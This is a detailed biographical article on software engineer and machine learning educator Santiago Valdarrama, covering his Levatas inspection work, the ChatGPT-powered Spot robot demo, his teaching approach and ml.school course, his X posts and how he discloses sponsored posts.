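# Santiago Valdarrama: engineer, machine learning teacher and commentator on X

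## Career in software engineering and computer vision

Santiago Valdarrama is a Cuban-born software engineer who worked for more than twelve years at Levatas, a software company in West Palm Beach, Florida, where he came to lead the computer vision work. He is better known for writing about AI and programming on X, where he has several hundred thousand followers as @svpino, and for ml.school, his course for working engineers. His engineering career began before either, and he draws on it in both.

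Four terms come up constantly in his work. In machine learning, engineers build software by fitting a program's behaviour to data instead of writing it out rule by rule. The fitted program is called a model, and it turns an input, such as an image or a question, into a prediction or an answer. Computer vision is machine learning for images and video. A large language model is a model trained on text that answers questions and writes prose or code. The best-known product of this kind is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022.

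### From Camagüey to computer vision

Nearly all the available information about Valdarrama's education comes from him. His CV on GitHub, under the name Santiago, lists a 2004 bachelor's degree in information technology from the University of Camagüey, Cuba. His courses were mostly standard for programmers at the time (data structures, databases, software engineering), but included one in artificial intelligence. He also mentions medals from national computer science competitions. In a 2021 DataTalks.Club interview, *From Software Engineering to Machine Learning*, he recalled that students relied on a couple of books and each other until they first got internet access in 2000 or 2001. He moved to the United States on 1 May 2009.

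Levatas hired him as a senior software engineer in October 2010. He became an engineering manager three years later and director of engineering in May 2016, and worked on software for clients such as IBM, Dell and HSBC. He lists different clients in different places. Real Python's *Santiago Valdarrama*, his author page on the Python tutorial site, lists IBM, Dell, Cisco and the power company NextEra Energy. ML School's *Learn to Build AI & Machine Learning Systems That Don't Suck*, the sales page for his course, adds Disney, Boston Dynamics, G4S, Anheuser-Busch and HP. All three lists include IBM and Dell. None matches clients to specific work, so they show what sort of customer he served but little about his own contribution.

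Around 2015, Valdarrama decided to take a master's in computer science through Georgia Tech's online programme. He told DataTalks.Club that he "didn't have any interest" in machine learning at that point, but the coursework changed that. He took classes in computer vision and reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding good outcomes), worked for two semesters as a teaching assistant in graduate algorithms, and finished in 2019 with a specialisation in machine learning. In October 2018, before he graduated, he became director of computer vision solutions at Levatas.

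He dislikes hearing this called a transition and prefers to say that he added machine learning to his existing skills. The dates support him, since he was fourteen years past his first degree and already running an engineering department when he first held a machine learning title. This background matters when he tells other engineers how to enter the field, because few of them will start with as much experience.

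No source gives the date he left Levatas. He was there in April 2023, when trade reporters described him as one of the company's AI specialists. A copy of his CV from April 2024 lists the job as current, but this is weak evidence because the CV may have been out of date. The current ML School page lists no employer, and he mentions consulting in his posts from early 2026. He began teaching the course in March 2023, so the two jobs overlapped for at least a short time.

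According to the same page, he has three decades of experience. As of 2026, that would mean he started in the mid-1990s, about eight years before he earned his bachelor's degree. The "more than two decades" on his CV fits the rest of the record better.

### Inspection work at Levatas

By the early 2020s Levatas was selling automated inspection. Factories, refineries and power plants are full of dials, pipes and motors that somebody has to walk round and check. A company can fit a sensor to each one, which gets expensive at a site with thousands, or send a camera on regular rounds. Chris Nielsen, Levatas's founder and chief executive, argued for the camera in an interview for Fast Company Middle East's *Boston Dynamics robodog just got a ChatGPT brain*. A walking robot or a drone could carry the camera, or it could be mounted on a wall. Innovations of the World's company profile, *Levatas*,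 also lists unmanned submersibles.

Levatas supplied models that analysed images from industrial plants to read analogue dials and detect corrosion, overheating components, spills on the floor or people where nobody should be. The system then alerted the staff. Daniel Bruce, the company's chief product officer, said in a profile by the conference organiser Ai4 that customers wanted to know that a pipe was leaking, or that a gauge stood at 90 PSI and someone had to act, rather than receive a picture of the pipe.

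Valdarrama says his part in this was a platform that combined such predictions with human review, in which a person checks or approves a model's output before it takes effect. He describes it as the company's flagship product and himself as the main contributor to its core engine, which he and a small team wrote in Python. He spent much of his remaining time getting models to run reliably on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, in production, where real users depend on them.

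His CV does not name the platform. Ai4's profile calls the engine behind Levatas's products Vinsa, which seems to be the same platform or a closely related one. The team prepares the data, picks the best-performing model, deploys it and monitors it. People's feedback then goes back into training, so that the model improves with use and stays current. Bruce summed up the company's business as "augmenting humans, not replacing them". The profile is marketing copy from a content partner of the organiser, and it has no figures on how often reviewers overruled a model or how much their feedback improved accuracy. But Levatas made a review step its flagship product, which suggests that it did not trust its models to work alone.

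The rest of what is known about his engineering is a list of one-line project descriptions:

- a process that analyses a video feed and flags break-ins at an amusement park
- an application that connects to the cameras of a walking robot and makes it react to what they pick up
- a Python library that moves images between different AWS services
- a project for running object-detection models on SageMaker, Amazon's machine learning service
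- older and smaller things, among them an Android app for following stock prices and a simple blog engine

For the amusement park he used OpenCV, a standard library for handling images and video, and TensorFlow, Google's library for building machine learning models. In such a system, OpenCV would normally split the feed into frames and a TensorFlow model would detect people in them. False alarms are usually the hard part, since a guard who gets ten a night stops checking them. He does not report how often the system raised false alarms or how well it performed otherwise. He introduces the list as a mix of private and public projects in which he "participated", so he may not have done all the work alone.

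Outside sources confirm much more about Levatas than about Valdarrama. IoT World Today's *ChatGPT Gives Boston Dynamics' Robot Dog a Voice* reported that Levatas had raised $5.5 million in 2022 for its work on industrial robots. In June 2023 Levatas announced a partnership with Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the four-legged walking robot Spot. Under the deal, Spot's 3.3 software release gave Boston Dynamics's customers access to a Levatas model that detects and reads analogue gauges, the first inspection tool based on computer vision on that platform. The two companies had by then worked together for three years, and they named Anheuser-Busch InBev, BMW, the utility Avangrid and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries as joint customers. The announcement quotes executives from both firms but does not mention Valdarrama. It does show that a leading robot maker was willing to offer its customers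 a model made by the team he led.

### ChatGPT on the Spot robot

His most widely reported engineering work came two months before that announcement and had little to do with vision. On 25 April 2023 he posted a video on X with the words "We integrated ChatGPT with our robots." In the video, the robot Spot answers spoken questions out loud.

Spot makes its rounds on automated missions, each defined by a configuration file that lists where to go and what to check. Valdarrama called these files "miles-long" and "hard-to-understand", and only technical staff could work with them. Each mission also recorded a lot of data, with no simple way to query it. A shift supervisor who wanted to know whether anything had looked wrong on the last round had to search a spreadsheet or find an engineer.

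Levatas's answer was to use a language model to read the data, which didn't require training a new one. Valdarrama explained in the thread accompanying the video that the team showed ChatGPT the configuration files and the mission results, then asked questions "using that context". Voicebot's *ChatGPT Lets Robot Dog Say a Lot More Than Woof* quotes the thread at length. Nielsen added that the team gave the model instructions on how to interpret the raw data along with the data itself.

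A question then passed through several programs, most of them commercially available, which Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* lists. A transcription program turned the worker's speech into text. ChatGPT interpreted the question, searched the files for the answer and wrote a reply. Google's text-to-speech service turned the reply into speech, and Levatas's own code connected the programs. The robot also responded to yes-or-no questions by bowing for yes and twisting from side to side for no. PC Gamer's *Engineers added ChatGPT to a robot dog and now it can talk* noted that the video in which these gestures look spontaneous also shows the team programming them.

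Spot answered simple questions about its battery level, whether it was standing, how many inspections its next mission included and what it had done on the last one. Nielsen stressed a more useful possibility, which was to compare results across missions without anyone having to write a program for it first. When asked its name, the robot mistakenly answered "OpenAI". This was consistent with the design, since the model could report well on the information the engineers gave it but relied on its training for everything else.

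Very little of this involved autonomy. People planned the robot's mission, and the language model read the plan and the results and talked about them. It could also pass on simple orders, such as to sit or return to the dock. Nielsen hoped that groups of Spots would one day explore a site with only a general goal, choosing where to go and what to inspect, and report back. He thought this would have to wait until models as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, could run on the robot. The 2023 version needed an internet connection, which many large plants don't have throughout the site.

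Levatas had built an interface to data that used the robot as a loudspeaker, whereas the robot's maker, Boston Dynamics, later used language models to direct what the robot did. In a tour-guide demonstration built on Spot, the company set out to use the models as "autonomy tools", with the robot making decisions in real time from the model's output. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes a further project, which grew out of a hackathon in 2025. Engineers explained a task in ordinary language to Google's Gemini Robotics model, and the model directed Spot through it.

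Accounts differ on how freely a person could talk to Spot. Scientific American reported that the machine treated "back up" and "get back" as the same order, and Nielsen promised customers plain English. But Ted Larson, who runs the robotics firm OLogic, wrote in *What does ChatGPT mean for robotics?* (2023) that Spot "still needed specific phrases and procedures" to hold a conversation. The video partly supports him, since it shows the engineers adding particular terms to Spot's dictionary so that it would return the right information. Both accounts are probably right about different parts of the system. A language model can easily handle two ways of saying "reverse", but someone has to supply the name a plant uses for its third compressor.

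The robots' ownership also caused some confusion. The design site Core77 wrote that Valdarrama "owns multiple Spot robot dogs" and had decided to fit one out as an experiment. This looks like a misreading of "our robots", which meant a company's robots; nothing suggests that he owned a Spot himself. He was posting as "we", and Futurism credited the programming to him and a colleague. IoT World Today and The Independent's *ChatGPT robot dogs can now 'talk' thanks to AI* both attributed the trials to Levatas.

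### The public alarm and his reply

Much of the audience joked or worried about the robot rather than seeing it as a query tool. Futurism collected some of the responses. Washington Post columnist Philip Bump reminded readers of the robot dog that always prompts jokes about future overlords and added, "It has AI now." Another user posted a clip of a humanoid robot with a machine gun and joked that people would look back on the day as a turning point. Core77's writer was serious. The writer thought the waggling was a terrible idea because it invites people to forget that they are dealing with a machine, and asked how long free-roaming robots with opaque software would stay obedient.

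Valdarrama replied the next day that 90% of the comments were about the end of civilization, while 99% of data scientists were "still figuring out how to split their tabular datasets". Splitting a dataset means setting some rows aside before fitting a model, so that the model can later be tested on data that wasn't used to fit it. Beginners learn this early, but people often get it wrong. He invented the percentages for the joke, but he was making the serious point that the public was picturing an uprising while the profession was still struggling with its basics.

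That is a fair answer to the machine-gun clip, but it does not address a narrower objection, that a robot may act on a language model's mistakes. When the Boston Globe asked Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University and a prominent critic of language models, what could go wrong with the Levatas project, he answered "A lot", according to Boston.com's *How worried are you about the rise of artificial intelligence*. His general argument, which Scientific American reports in connection with a Google robot, is that a language model may misunderstand what a person wants or miss what a request implies, and the robot then acts on the mistake. Jesse Thomason, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who builds such systems, told the magazine that he did not think it generally safe to put language models into customer-facing products,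 with or without a robot. Stefanie Tellex, a roboticist at Brown University, was less worried. She thought a robot was probably one of the safest places to put a language model, compared with uses such as writing phishing messages and fake news.

Nielsen also considered the voice interface a safety feature, because anyone on the floor could stop the robot by speaking to it, whereas previously only a single remote operator could. That works only if the software understands the order, which Marcus doubted. With the system Valdarrama showed, though, the more likely failure was a false answer that went unnoticed, since language models sometimes make things up and a worker who asks which readings were out of range will tend to believe the answer. Neither Valdarrama nor Nielsen gave a figure for how often Spot's spoken answers matched the files. Scientific American reported that the prototype worked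 well because Levatas kept it to the industrial settings it was built for.

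## Teaching machine learning to software engineers

Valdarrama was already an experienced programmer when he came to machine learning, and he mostly teaches people in the same position. He told DataTalks.Club in 2021 that an engineer who can already write software is "halfway home". He thinks the rest is less frightening than most engineers expect, and that they can learn it while working on a problem. In this approach, called problem-first learning, a student starts with a task and learns only the theory it requires, whereas a traditional course teaches years of mathematics before the first application.

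Shortly before that interview he had posted a thread of seven lessons for people starting out:

1. Start today with whatever course is already in your bookmarks, because there is no best one.
2. Expect to study for your whole career. The field is no shortcut to money.
3. Find other people to learn with.
4. Make something out of every course or chapter, even if it is only a post explaining it.
5. Don't let the mathematics scare you off.
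6. Practise analysing a problem before you look for code that solves it.
7. You can use an algorithm without understanding every detail of it.

Most of this would suit a beginner in any technical field, but the fifth and seventh lessons are contentious. The sixth seems to clash with his high opinion of coding, but he meant it for students who can already program. He wanted them to put the code aside for a while and think about which model suits the problem and where the model's errors come from.

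### Is coding or mathematics the obstacle?

His fifth lesson comes from a machine learning class in his master's degree. He recalled that nearly everyone was afraid of the mathematics, but the students who failed to finish were those who couldn't turn the ideas into code. At work, too, he saw that the colleagues who struggled most were the ones who couldn't build things. Nine times out of ten, he would bet on the newcomer who can already develop software. He is drawing on personal experience and has no count of who dropped out or why.

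*Software Developers Learning Machine Learning* (Cai and Guo, 2019) reports contrary evidence from a summer 2018 survey of visitors to the website of TensorFlow.js, a machine learning library for web browsers. Of the 232 answers about what had held people back, 42% mentioned weak mathematics or a poor grasp of the concepts. Only 21% mentioned implementation, such as structuring a model or getting it to run fast enough.

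Most of the respondents were skilled programmers, so few were likely to report weak coding. They also reported what they felt they lacked, which may differ from what makes people quit. But the result is still awkward for Valdarrama, because he teaches skilled programmers. If they can already code, the concepts and the mathematics are what's left to hold them back. However, the respondents asked for best practices and for someone to turn the mathematical jargon into practical tips, which is close to what he offers.

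### The Titanic exercise

For a first project, he sends engineers to Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions. In one of its free tutorials, students get a list of Titanic passengers with details such as sex, age and ticket class, and whether each one survived. They use it to predict which other passengers survived. The tutorial uses a decision tree and requires only some knowledge of Python.

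A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that the algorithm chooses from the data. With Kaggle's data on Titanic passengers, it tries questions such as whether the passenger was female, under ten or in third class, and keeps the one that best separates the survivors from the dead. The first split is by sex, because about three-quarters of the women survived and fewer than one in five of the men. The algorithm then repeats the search within each group. Among the women it picks ticket class, because nearly all of those in first and second class survived but only half of those in third. To predict whether a new passenger survived, the program follows the answers down the branches and gives the most common outcome among the known passengers in the same final group.

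A programmer could write the first of these rules by hand after glancing at the data, and it would be right for nearly four in five passengers. Finding the next ten by hand is much harder. Valdarrama values this moment, when students see why ordinary programming is no longer enough and what the new tool is for. They then fit the tree with a few lines of scikit-learn, the standard Python library for such algorithms, and leave the mathematics of how the algorithm compares questions for later.

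He is less strict about this than the seventh lesson suggests. When a listener asked where to begin, he said that someone who wanted more theory could take Andrew Ng's introductory course on Coursera first, and that either route would work.

### The case for mathematics first

In *A Rant About Typical ML Learning Resources*, Justin Skycak complains about people who have passed a machine learning course but can do little more than call a library. He says they look competent at routine work but get stuck when they have to debug a model or adapt one to an unusual setting. Skycak teaches mathematics and was building a rival kind of course, so he is not a neutral critic. He is criticizing the typical course rather than Valdarrama in particular.

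The Titanic exercise shows how a student who knows only the library call could go wrong. If nothing limits a decision tree's growth, it keeps adding questions until almost every passenger has a separate branch. It then scores almost perfectly on the passengers it was fitted to and worse on new ones, because its last few questions match only chance patterns in the original list. The student sees the high score and thinks the job is done.

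The theory matters more with neural networks, the layered models behind most modern AI. Engineers fit them by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each number in the model by a small step in the direction that reduces the error. If the steps are too large, the error can grow instead. An engineer who doesn't know the procedure won't know to try a smaller step and can only change settings at random. Valdarrama admitted that he had used neural networks for years but would have to look up gradient descent before he could explain it.

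Skycak argues in *Bottom-Up Versus Top-Down Arguments in Machine Learning Education* that most people can't learn the theory as the need arises. A student who wants to understand how a network computes its updates has to ask what a derivative is, then why the derivatives multiply, and so on back to mathematics they already know. The resulting reading list has gaps that the student can't see because they don't know the subject yet, and most students give up. Skycak would choose the subjects based on the student's goal, then have the student work through each one in order and do projects afterwards to pull the knowledge together. Skycak's *The Value of Foundational Math Knowledge in Machine Learning* gives the minimum as calculus, linear algebra, and probability and statistics.

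Valdarrama answers with an analogy to sorting. Python sorts lists with an algorithm called Timsort, and he knows very good Python programmers who have never heard the name. If a sort went wrong, they could study the algorithm then. He thinks understanding comes in degrees and that more of it helps, but that nobody should have to prove they have it before they start coding, a requirement he called "bullshit advice".

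The sorting analogy is weaker than it looks. Valdarrama told the interviewer that sorting had never failed him, but machine learning models fail often, and the failures are easy to miss because a bad model still returns a prediction for every input. An engineer who plans to study the theory when something breaks might not notice that it has. His comparison with replacing an electrical outlet has the same problem. He said he would rather watch a video than spend four years studying physics, and learn later why touching the wrong wire electrocutes people. He laughed this off as a bad analogy, and it is, because people need to know which wire is dangerous before they start.

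His better reply is to limit the claim to people who want to work in industry. He says he has no experience of research and doesn't dare advise on it. That answers much of Skycak's case, which is about learners who want to read and implement research papers. But debugging is needed at least as much in industry, so the reply leaves that part of the case unanswered.

Chaudhury, Guo and Chilana (2022), in *There's no way to keep up!*, interviewed 22 people who were learning machine learning informally. They tended to concentrate on the task in front of them, and had the most trouble judging their own progress. This is some evidence against "study it when it breaks", but two of the interviewees' experiences support Valdarrama's view. A linguist with no programming background found that committing to a working prototype had kept him going, and a physician who was working through courses in probability,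 statistics and linear algebra had yet to build anything.

Neither teacher has a study comparing the two methods. Skycak cites several years of teaching high-school students, one of whom won a $250,000 science prize, but a single prizewinner is weak evidence about the average student. Valdarrama says problem-first learning worked for him and for many people he has watched. Problem-first learning seems a reasonable way for a working engineer to begin, provided they learn the postponed theory before their model reaches real users.

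### From tutorials to ml.school

Real Python publishes tutorials by Valdarrama and lists him as a contributor to its courses. By 2021 he also had his own course, about 100 minutes of career advice for people who wanted to enter machine learning but didn't know how. It covered books, jobs and what to expect, and suggested about ten problems to try. He was already working on a replacement because he had learned so much since recording it.

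In April 2022, Valdarrama and Vladimir Haltakov launched Bnomial, a website that publishes one multiple-choice machine learning question a day. Each question is a short story with a problem in it, and the site scores the answer and explains it. In a thread he posted as Santiago, *A shortcut to keep up with machine learning fundamentals*, Valdarrama said that he was bad at memorising things and that the usual drills bored him, so he wanted something that took three minutes. He wrote on Product Hunt's *Bnomial* page that, less than three weeks after the launch, thousands of people were answering every day and the site had sold all its sponsorship slots up to June. The daily question was free. Bnomial's *Daily machine learning questions* later offered a subscription at $7.99 a month, which removed the advertisements and came with a book of 224 questions. Valdarrama and Haltakov's book *Everyday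 ML Questions* (2022) came out the same spring as the site.

Valdarrama tells beginners not to worry about the internals, but he built a daily drill in the fundamentals, which suggests he still thinks they matter. The drill also gives people who study alone some regular feedback on whether they have understood, which the interviewees in the 2022 study lacked.

His main course, ml.school, started in March 2023 and covers all the work around the model. He had earlier told DataTalks.Club that choosing and fitting a model is only one stage of a project, which also involves deciding whether machine learning is needed, collecting and cleaning data, and deploying and monitoring the result. Programmers have a head start because much of this work is ordinary engineering.

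As of February 2026, ML School cost a one-time $500 for access to every past and future run of the course. Each run has six live sessions over three weeks, on Mondays and Thursdays, with office hours on Wednesdays and recordings for anyone who misses a session. The course is advertised as having more than 20 hours of live teaching, although students are told to set aside at least four hours a week, or at least twelve in total. Valdarrama aims the course at developers, data scientists, data engineers, analysts and technical managers, and warns complete beginners that it will go too fast for them.

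Machine Learning School's *Building Machine Learning Systems*, the course's GitHub repository, holds a complete working system that anyone can copy and adapt without enrolling. In January 2025 its introduction covered how to train, evaluate, deploy and monitor a model, and didn't mention language models or agents (language models that carry out a task over several steps, using other software as they go). A year later the syllabus had a session on agents. In it, students learn to give a model knowledge it wasn't trained on, to tell a fixed workflow from an agent that chooses its own steps, and to connect agents to outside tools through MCP, a standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. At least the MCP material must be newer than the course. Earlier in the syllabus, students use language models to grade outputs too complex for a simple score.

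The other five sessions are mostly about data, evaluation, serving predictions and monitoring, which still matter when someone else trained the model. An engineer who rents a language model still has to measure how often its answers are wrong, even without ever running gradient descent. In that respect, the rise of language models has strengthened the case for problem-first learning since 2021.

Valdarrama says that more than 2,000 students have graduated. He doesn't say what graduating requires, and the course description mentions no exam or graded project, so the number is better evidence of demand than of skill. He also doesn't publish figures on what students went on to do. On the sales page, a student named Jose Reyes, of Cevo Australia, calls it the best machine learning course he has taken, but sellers choose which testimonials to show. Praise from elsewhere is for Valdarrama's earlier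 career course, not this one. The DataTalks.Club interviewer had watched that course and recommended it to his audience, though the interview was a friendly one.

### Two lessons from the syllabus

The second session is meant to explain why models that are 90% accurate are often useless. In an invented example, based on the kind of inspection work Levatas did, a plant has 1,000 gauges, 100 of them faulty. A model that classifies every gauge as sound is 90% accurate, because it is right about 900 of them, but it detects none of the faulty ones.

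Suppose a second model flags 200 gauges, 90 of which are faulty. It has raised 110 false alarms and missed ten faults, so it is wrong 120 times and only 88% accurate. A plant manager would still prefer it because its recall, the share of real faults it finds, is 90%, while the first model's is zero. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are genuine, is 45%. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the cost of sending someone to look compared with the cost of missing a fault. Google similarly advises developers in its teaching material to avoid using accuracy when one outcome is much rarer than the other.

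The arithmetic is no harder than division, which supports Valdarrama's view that useful work in industry takes less mathematics than people fear. But the example also supports Skycak's worry about people who only know the library, because scikit-learn's standard scoring function for this kind of model reports accuracy, and a beginner who sees 90% may well check nothing else.

The fifth session covers data drift, a change over time in the inputs a model receives. For example, engineers might train a model to read gauges from photographs of white dials with black needles, and it might read 95% of them correctly. If the plant then replaces a fifth of its gauges each quarter with ones that have black dials and white needles, and the model reads only half of the new ones correctly, its overall accuracy falls to 86% after one quarter. After a year, with four-fifths of the gauges replaced, it is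 59%. The software would not have changed or reported an error, and the model would still score 95% on the test the engineers ran before launch.

Engineers have to keep checking for this. They can compare incoming photographs with the ones they used to fit the model, and a sudden run of dark images would show up at once. They can also have people read a sample of the gauges and compare those readings with the model's, much as Levatas used human feedback to keep its models current. Then they have to decide whether to refit the model from scratch or update the one they have. Updating takes less computing, but a neural network updated only on black dials may lose its ability to read white ones, so the engineers need to include some of the old photographs.

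## Publishing on X, in the Underfitted newsletter and on YouTube

Valdarrama has posted more than 49,000 times on X, where a popular post of his can get a thousand times as many views as his course has had graduates. He also uses the account to advertise the course and to run sponsored posts, which companies have paid for or arranged with him.

### How the audience grew

By 2021 he was posting about machine learning every day, and the DataTalks.Club host assumed that listeners already knew him from Twitter (now X). About once a week he ran or joined a Twitter Space, a live audio session where listeners can ask questions. The software company Harper opened a new season of its podcast with him on 9 January 2023. In that episode, *S3 E01*, McCabe (2023) introduced him as "a well-known Machine Learning Engineer and content creator".

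His posts about ChatGPT had taken off the week before, when the product was about five weeks old. On 4 January he wrote that it had translated more than 200 lines of JavaScript into working Python in two minutes and saved him a couple of days of work. SuperX, a site that profiles X accounts, records about two million views for that post and more than five million for each of two others on 5 and 6 January. Until then he had mostly been explaining machine learning to readers who might want to enter the field one day, but any programmer could try ChatGPT the same evening.

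By early 2026 he was writing mostly about coding agents, which write, run and correct code with little prompting. On 2 February 2026 he said he couldn't remember the last time he had been as excited about something as he was about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The dated follower counts are all recent. LunarCrush, which tracks social media activity, counted about 437,500 followers in mid-February 2026. That was 11% more than a year earlier, so he must have had roughly 394,000 in early 2025. SuperX counted 448,763 on 24 April 2026. He had nearly nine-tenths of his present audience by early 2025, and his posts about coding agents have added to it fairly slowly.

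LunarCrush's engagement total for his posts fell by 52% over the year in which his following grew by 11%. The total is LunarCrush's own measure, not a count of views. Some of the fall may be due to a single post, because the earlier year included his most viewed post ever.

### Writing for a reader outside the field

When Valdarrama plans a thread, he asks himself how much jargon he can remove. He told DataTalks.Club that he starts by outlining what he wants to explain, then shows the outline to someone outside the field, who points out terms she doesn't know that seem obvious to him. He also asks himself whether a six-year-old could follow it. After posting a thread, he uses readers' questions about it in the next one.

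His example was a recent post on ensemble learning, which combines the predictions of several models. He wanted readers to know that the technique exists and when it might help, but didn't expect them to be able to build an ensemble afterwards.

Suppose three models each read a gauge correctly 80% of the time, and the program takes the majority answer. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time, because two models seldom fail on the same gauge. But if all three fail on the same scratched dials, voting doesn't improve accuracy. A writer who leaves out "unrelated" to keep the explanation simple therefore omits the condition that makes the method work. Valdarrama is aware of this problem, and described a constant battle over how easy he can make something "before it doesn't make sense anymore".

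He also said that he often posts about "stuff where I don't know what I'm talking about". He has just read about the subject and writes about it to learn it. The Spaces helped him learn too, since he had to prepare for questions. Someone who has just understood an idea probably remembers what was confusing about it, which helps a teacher. But a newcomer may not notice when a source is weak, and Valdarrama relies on his followers to challenge him.

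A post from 19 July 2023, with 5.7 million views, shows how that can go wrong. He wrote that "GPT-4 is getting worse over time, not better" and cited a study that he said showed the June version to be "objectively worse" than the March one. In his chart, the March version answered 97.6% of questions about whether a number was prime correctly, and the June version 2.4%.

The second figure, 2.4%, should have made him suspicious. A model that guesses on an even mix of prime and non-prime numbers will be right about half the time. To score 2.4% on that mix, it would have to tell primes from non-primes and then give the opposite answer. Much more likely, nearly all the test numbers were of one kind and the model had switched its usual answer. In that case, the March score didn't show skill either. His own course covers this problem in the lesson on models that are 90% accurate and useless.

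### Explanations and provocations

His explanatory posts tend to tell a short story. On 30 January 2026 he wrote about companies that try to serve open-source language models, which anyone can download, to large numbers of users. He says that half of his consulting work at the time was helping companies do this, and that everyone can run such a model on their own computer but few can serve it to thousands of people. He then tells the story in seven numbered steps. A team builds a prototype with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and it works. They follow a guide to put it online and invite some users. Responses slow down, the whole system halts, and the team blames DeepSeek and starts again with another model. He concludes that the trouble lies in serving the model to many people at once and never in the model itself.

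The post uses almost no technical vocabulary, and readers can check its logic with simple arithmetic. If an answer takes five seconds and the server handles one request at a time, a developer testing it alone waits five seconds, but when twenty people ask at once, the last one waits a hundred. Changing the model barely helps. His "always" is an exaggeration, since some models are too slow or too weak for the job, but the mistake he describes is easy to make.

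He puts a lot of work into first lines. upcarta, a site where users collect links, lists several of his threads from this period. In one from 3 March 2023, he tells readers that they learned the most powerful technique for probability problems when they were seven, but they have to open the thread to find out what it is. In another, from later that month, he promises a story about a psychic. A 13-part thread from December 2022 opens with the mistaken belief that building a machine learning system is like building ordinary software.

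The short provocations use the same kind of opening and often contain nothing else. The figures below come from SuperX, with view counts rounded. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, and can count the same person more than once.

| Date | Opening words | Views | Bookmarks | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2023 | "AI will not replace you." | 5.3 million | 2,331 | 951 |
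| 6 January 2023 | "11 ways ChatGPT saves me hours" | 5.4 million | 26,990 | 799 |
| 14 March 2023 | "Instagram is dead." | 16.5 million | 28,196 | 2,396 |
| 26 August 2023 | "To start with Machine Learning" | 2.4 million | 21,994 | 209 |
| 27 August 2023 | "Scrum is a cancer." | 4.8 million | 13,058 | 2,215 |
| 3 July 2024 | "Apple will blow everyone out of the water." | 49.3 million | 34,840 | 4,646 |
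| 15 March 2025 | "This is the best laptop in the world." | 14.1 million | 11,027 | 1,836 |

The two posts from January 2023 appeared a day apart and got almost the same number of views. The first is a ten-word slogan, and the second opens a 16-part list for people who write code. The slogan got more likes, but readers bookmarked the list nearly twelve times as often, presumably to come back to it.

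The first August post is a beginner's study plan that starts with Python and two free courses. The next day he attacked Scrum, a widely used method of running software projects in short cycles with regular meetings, and that post drew twice the views and more than ten times the replies. People who have sat through those meetings tend to have opinions about them, while a list of courses leaves little to argue about.

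His most viewed post consists of eight words above a 65-second video that another user, Marc Vidal, had posted first. The video probably attracted many of the views, so the post's popularity is weak evidence about his writing. Readers bookmarked the study plan about 13 times as often per view, which makes view counts a poor guide to which posts his followers find useful.

"Instagram is dead" mixes the two styles. It predicts that AI will generate every image on social media within three to five years, then shows how with a few lines of Python. The three-year mark passed in March 2026, and people still post photographs. The prediction got programmers to look at the code, which may have been its purpose.

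He doesn't always stick to a provocation for long. On 26 January 2026 he posted just three words, "clawdbot is overhyped", about an AI agent that had suddenly become popular. Five days later he told followers where to create an account to try it under its new name, MoltBot. A tool can be both overhyped and worth trying, but he didn't make that distinction in the first post.

### Underfitted

Valdarrama's newsletter and YouTube channel are both called Underfitted, a machine learning joke. A model underfits when it is too simple to capture the pattern in the data. The opposite is overfitting, as with the decision tree that gives every Titanic passenger a separate branch.

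The newsletter, published on Substack, is advertised as "short, fundamental ideas" for people who build machine learning systems. Its entry in Reletter, a directory of newsletters, listed 27 issues in late 2024. Three of the latest four were for paying subscribers. Two of those showed how to build an AI assistant that listens and sees through a webcam, and the third described how Valdarrama used AI to spend 20–30% less time writing code. In the free issue, he argued that machine learning education fails people who want to solve real problems at a company, which is also his case for ml.school.

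The directory lists the newsletter as weekly, but those four issues came out over about half a year. Each got between 14 and 22 likes, while his popular posts on X get tens of thousands. He doesn't seem to have made the newsletter a priority since. In April 2026, his X profile linked to the course, the YouTube channel and a page for companies that want to work with him, but not to the newsletter.

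Video suits some of his current subjects better than text because a coding agent's work is easier to follow on screen. He also posts recordings directly on X. In one from 2 February 2026, he showed the difference between telling an agent how to do something and describing only the goal. He said he was describing only the goal more often as the models improved, and demonstrated this with an agent called Quest.

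### Sponsored posts

Valdarrama is open about working with companies. In early 2023 his profile linked to a page about sponsorships, and in 2026 the link was labelled "Collaborations". Bnomial, his daily quiz site, was already selling sponsorship slots in 2022.

On 22 September 2025 he advertised Nebius, which rents out the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. He quoted prices of $2.00 an hour for an H100 chip and $2.30 for the faster H200, and called them the "best GPU prices you'll find out there". He wrote in the same post that Nebius "is collaborating with me on this post". On 10 February 2026 he recommended Trigger.dev, a platform for running AI agents, and disclosed the collaboration in the post's second sentence.

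In other threads the disclosure comes later. On 29 January 2026 he wrote that he was using add-ons for Claude from Apify, a company whose tools collect data from websites. In a separate post further down, he thanked Apify for collaborating. A thread on 5 February opened with "Virtual assistants should be scared" and praised Genspark, an AI workspace that costs $19.99 a month. He thanked the company for "partnering with me" in a later post. Someone who saw only the first post would have taken it for an ordinary recommendation. A post with no disclosure may therefore still belong to a sponsored thread.

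Readers can tell from "collaborating" that the company had a part in the post, but not whether it paid him a fee, whether it approved the wording, or whether he had used the product before the deal. Few readers would notice that the sign-up link in the Apify thread carried his name as a tag, which normally lets a company count the customers someone sends. He didn't say whether he earned anything from those sign-ups.

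Readers also can't judge his recommendations by his enthusiasm, because he is enthusiastic about nearly all of them. He has said that Nebius had the best prices and that his MacBook was the best laptop in the world, and on 1 February 2026 he called his own course "the best AI/ML Engineering cohort you'll ever take".

He is sceptical when other people make promises about advertising. In January 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT and said the company would not take money to influence its answers. Valdarrama replied with almost the same promise and attributed it to "Google, 1998". His followers could reasonably apply that scepticism to his own sponsored posts, even though he often knows the subject well. He spends half his consulting time getting open-source models to run at scale, so he has good reason to know what a rented chip should cost.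 But a sponsored post is unlikely to mention a cheaper rival, and the Nebius one included no competitor's price. Readers could look up those prices themselves, but they could not look up the claim about virtual assistants.

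## Views on AI and the future of software engineers

Valdarrama expects AI to change what software engineers do without making them unnecessary. He summed this up on 5 January 2023 in a post that LunarCrush lists among his most popular: "AI will not replace you. A person using AI will". The tools have improved a lot since then, and he now works very differently, but he still stands by the claim.

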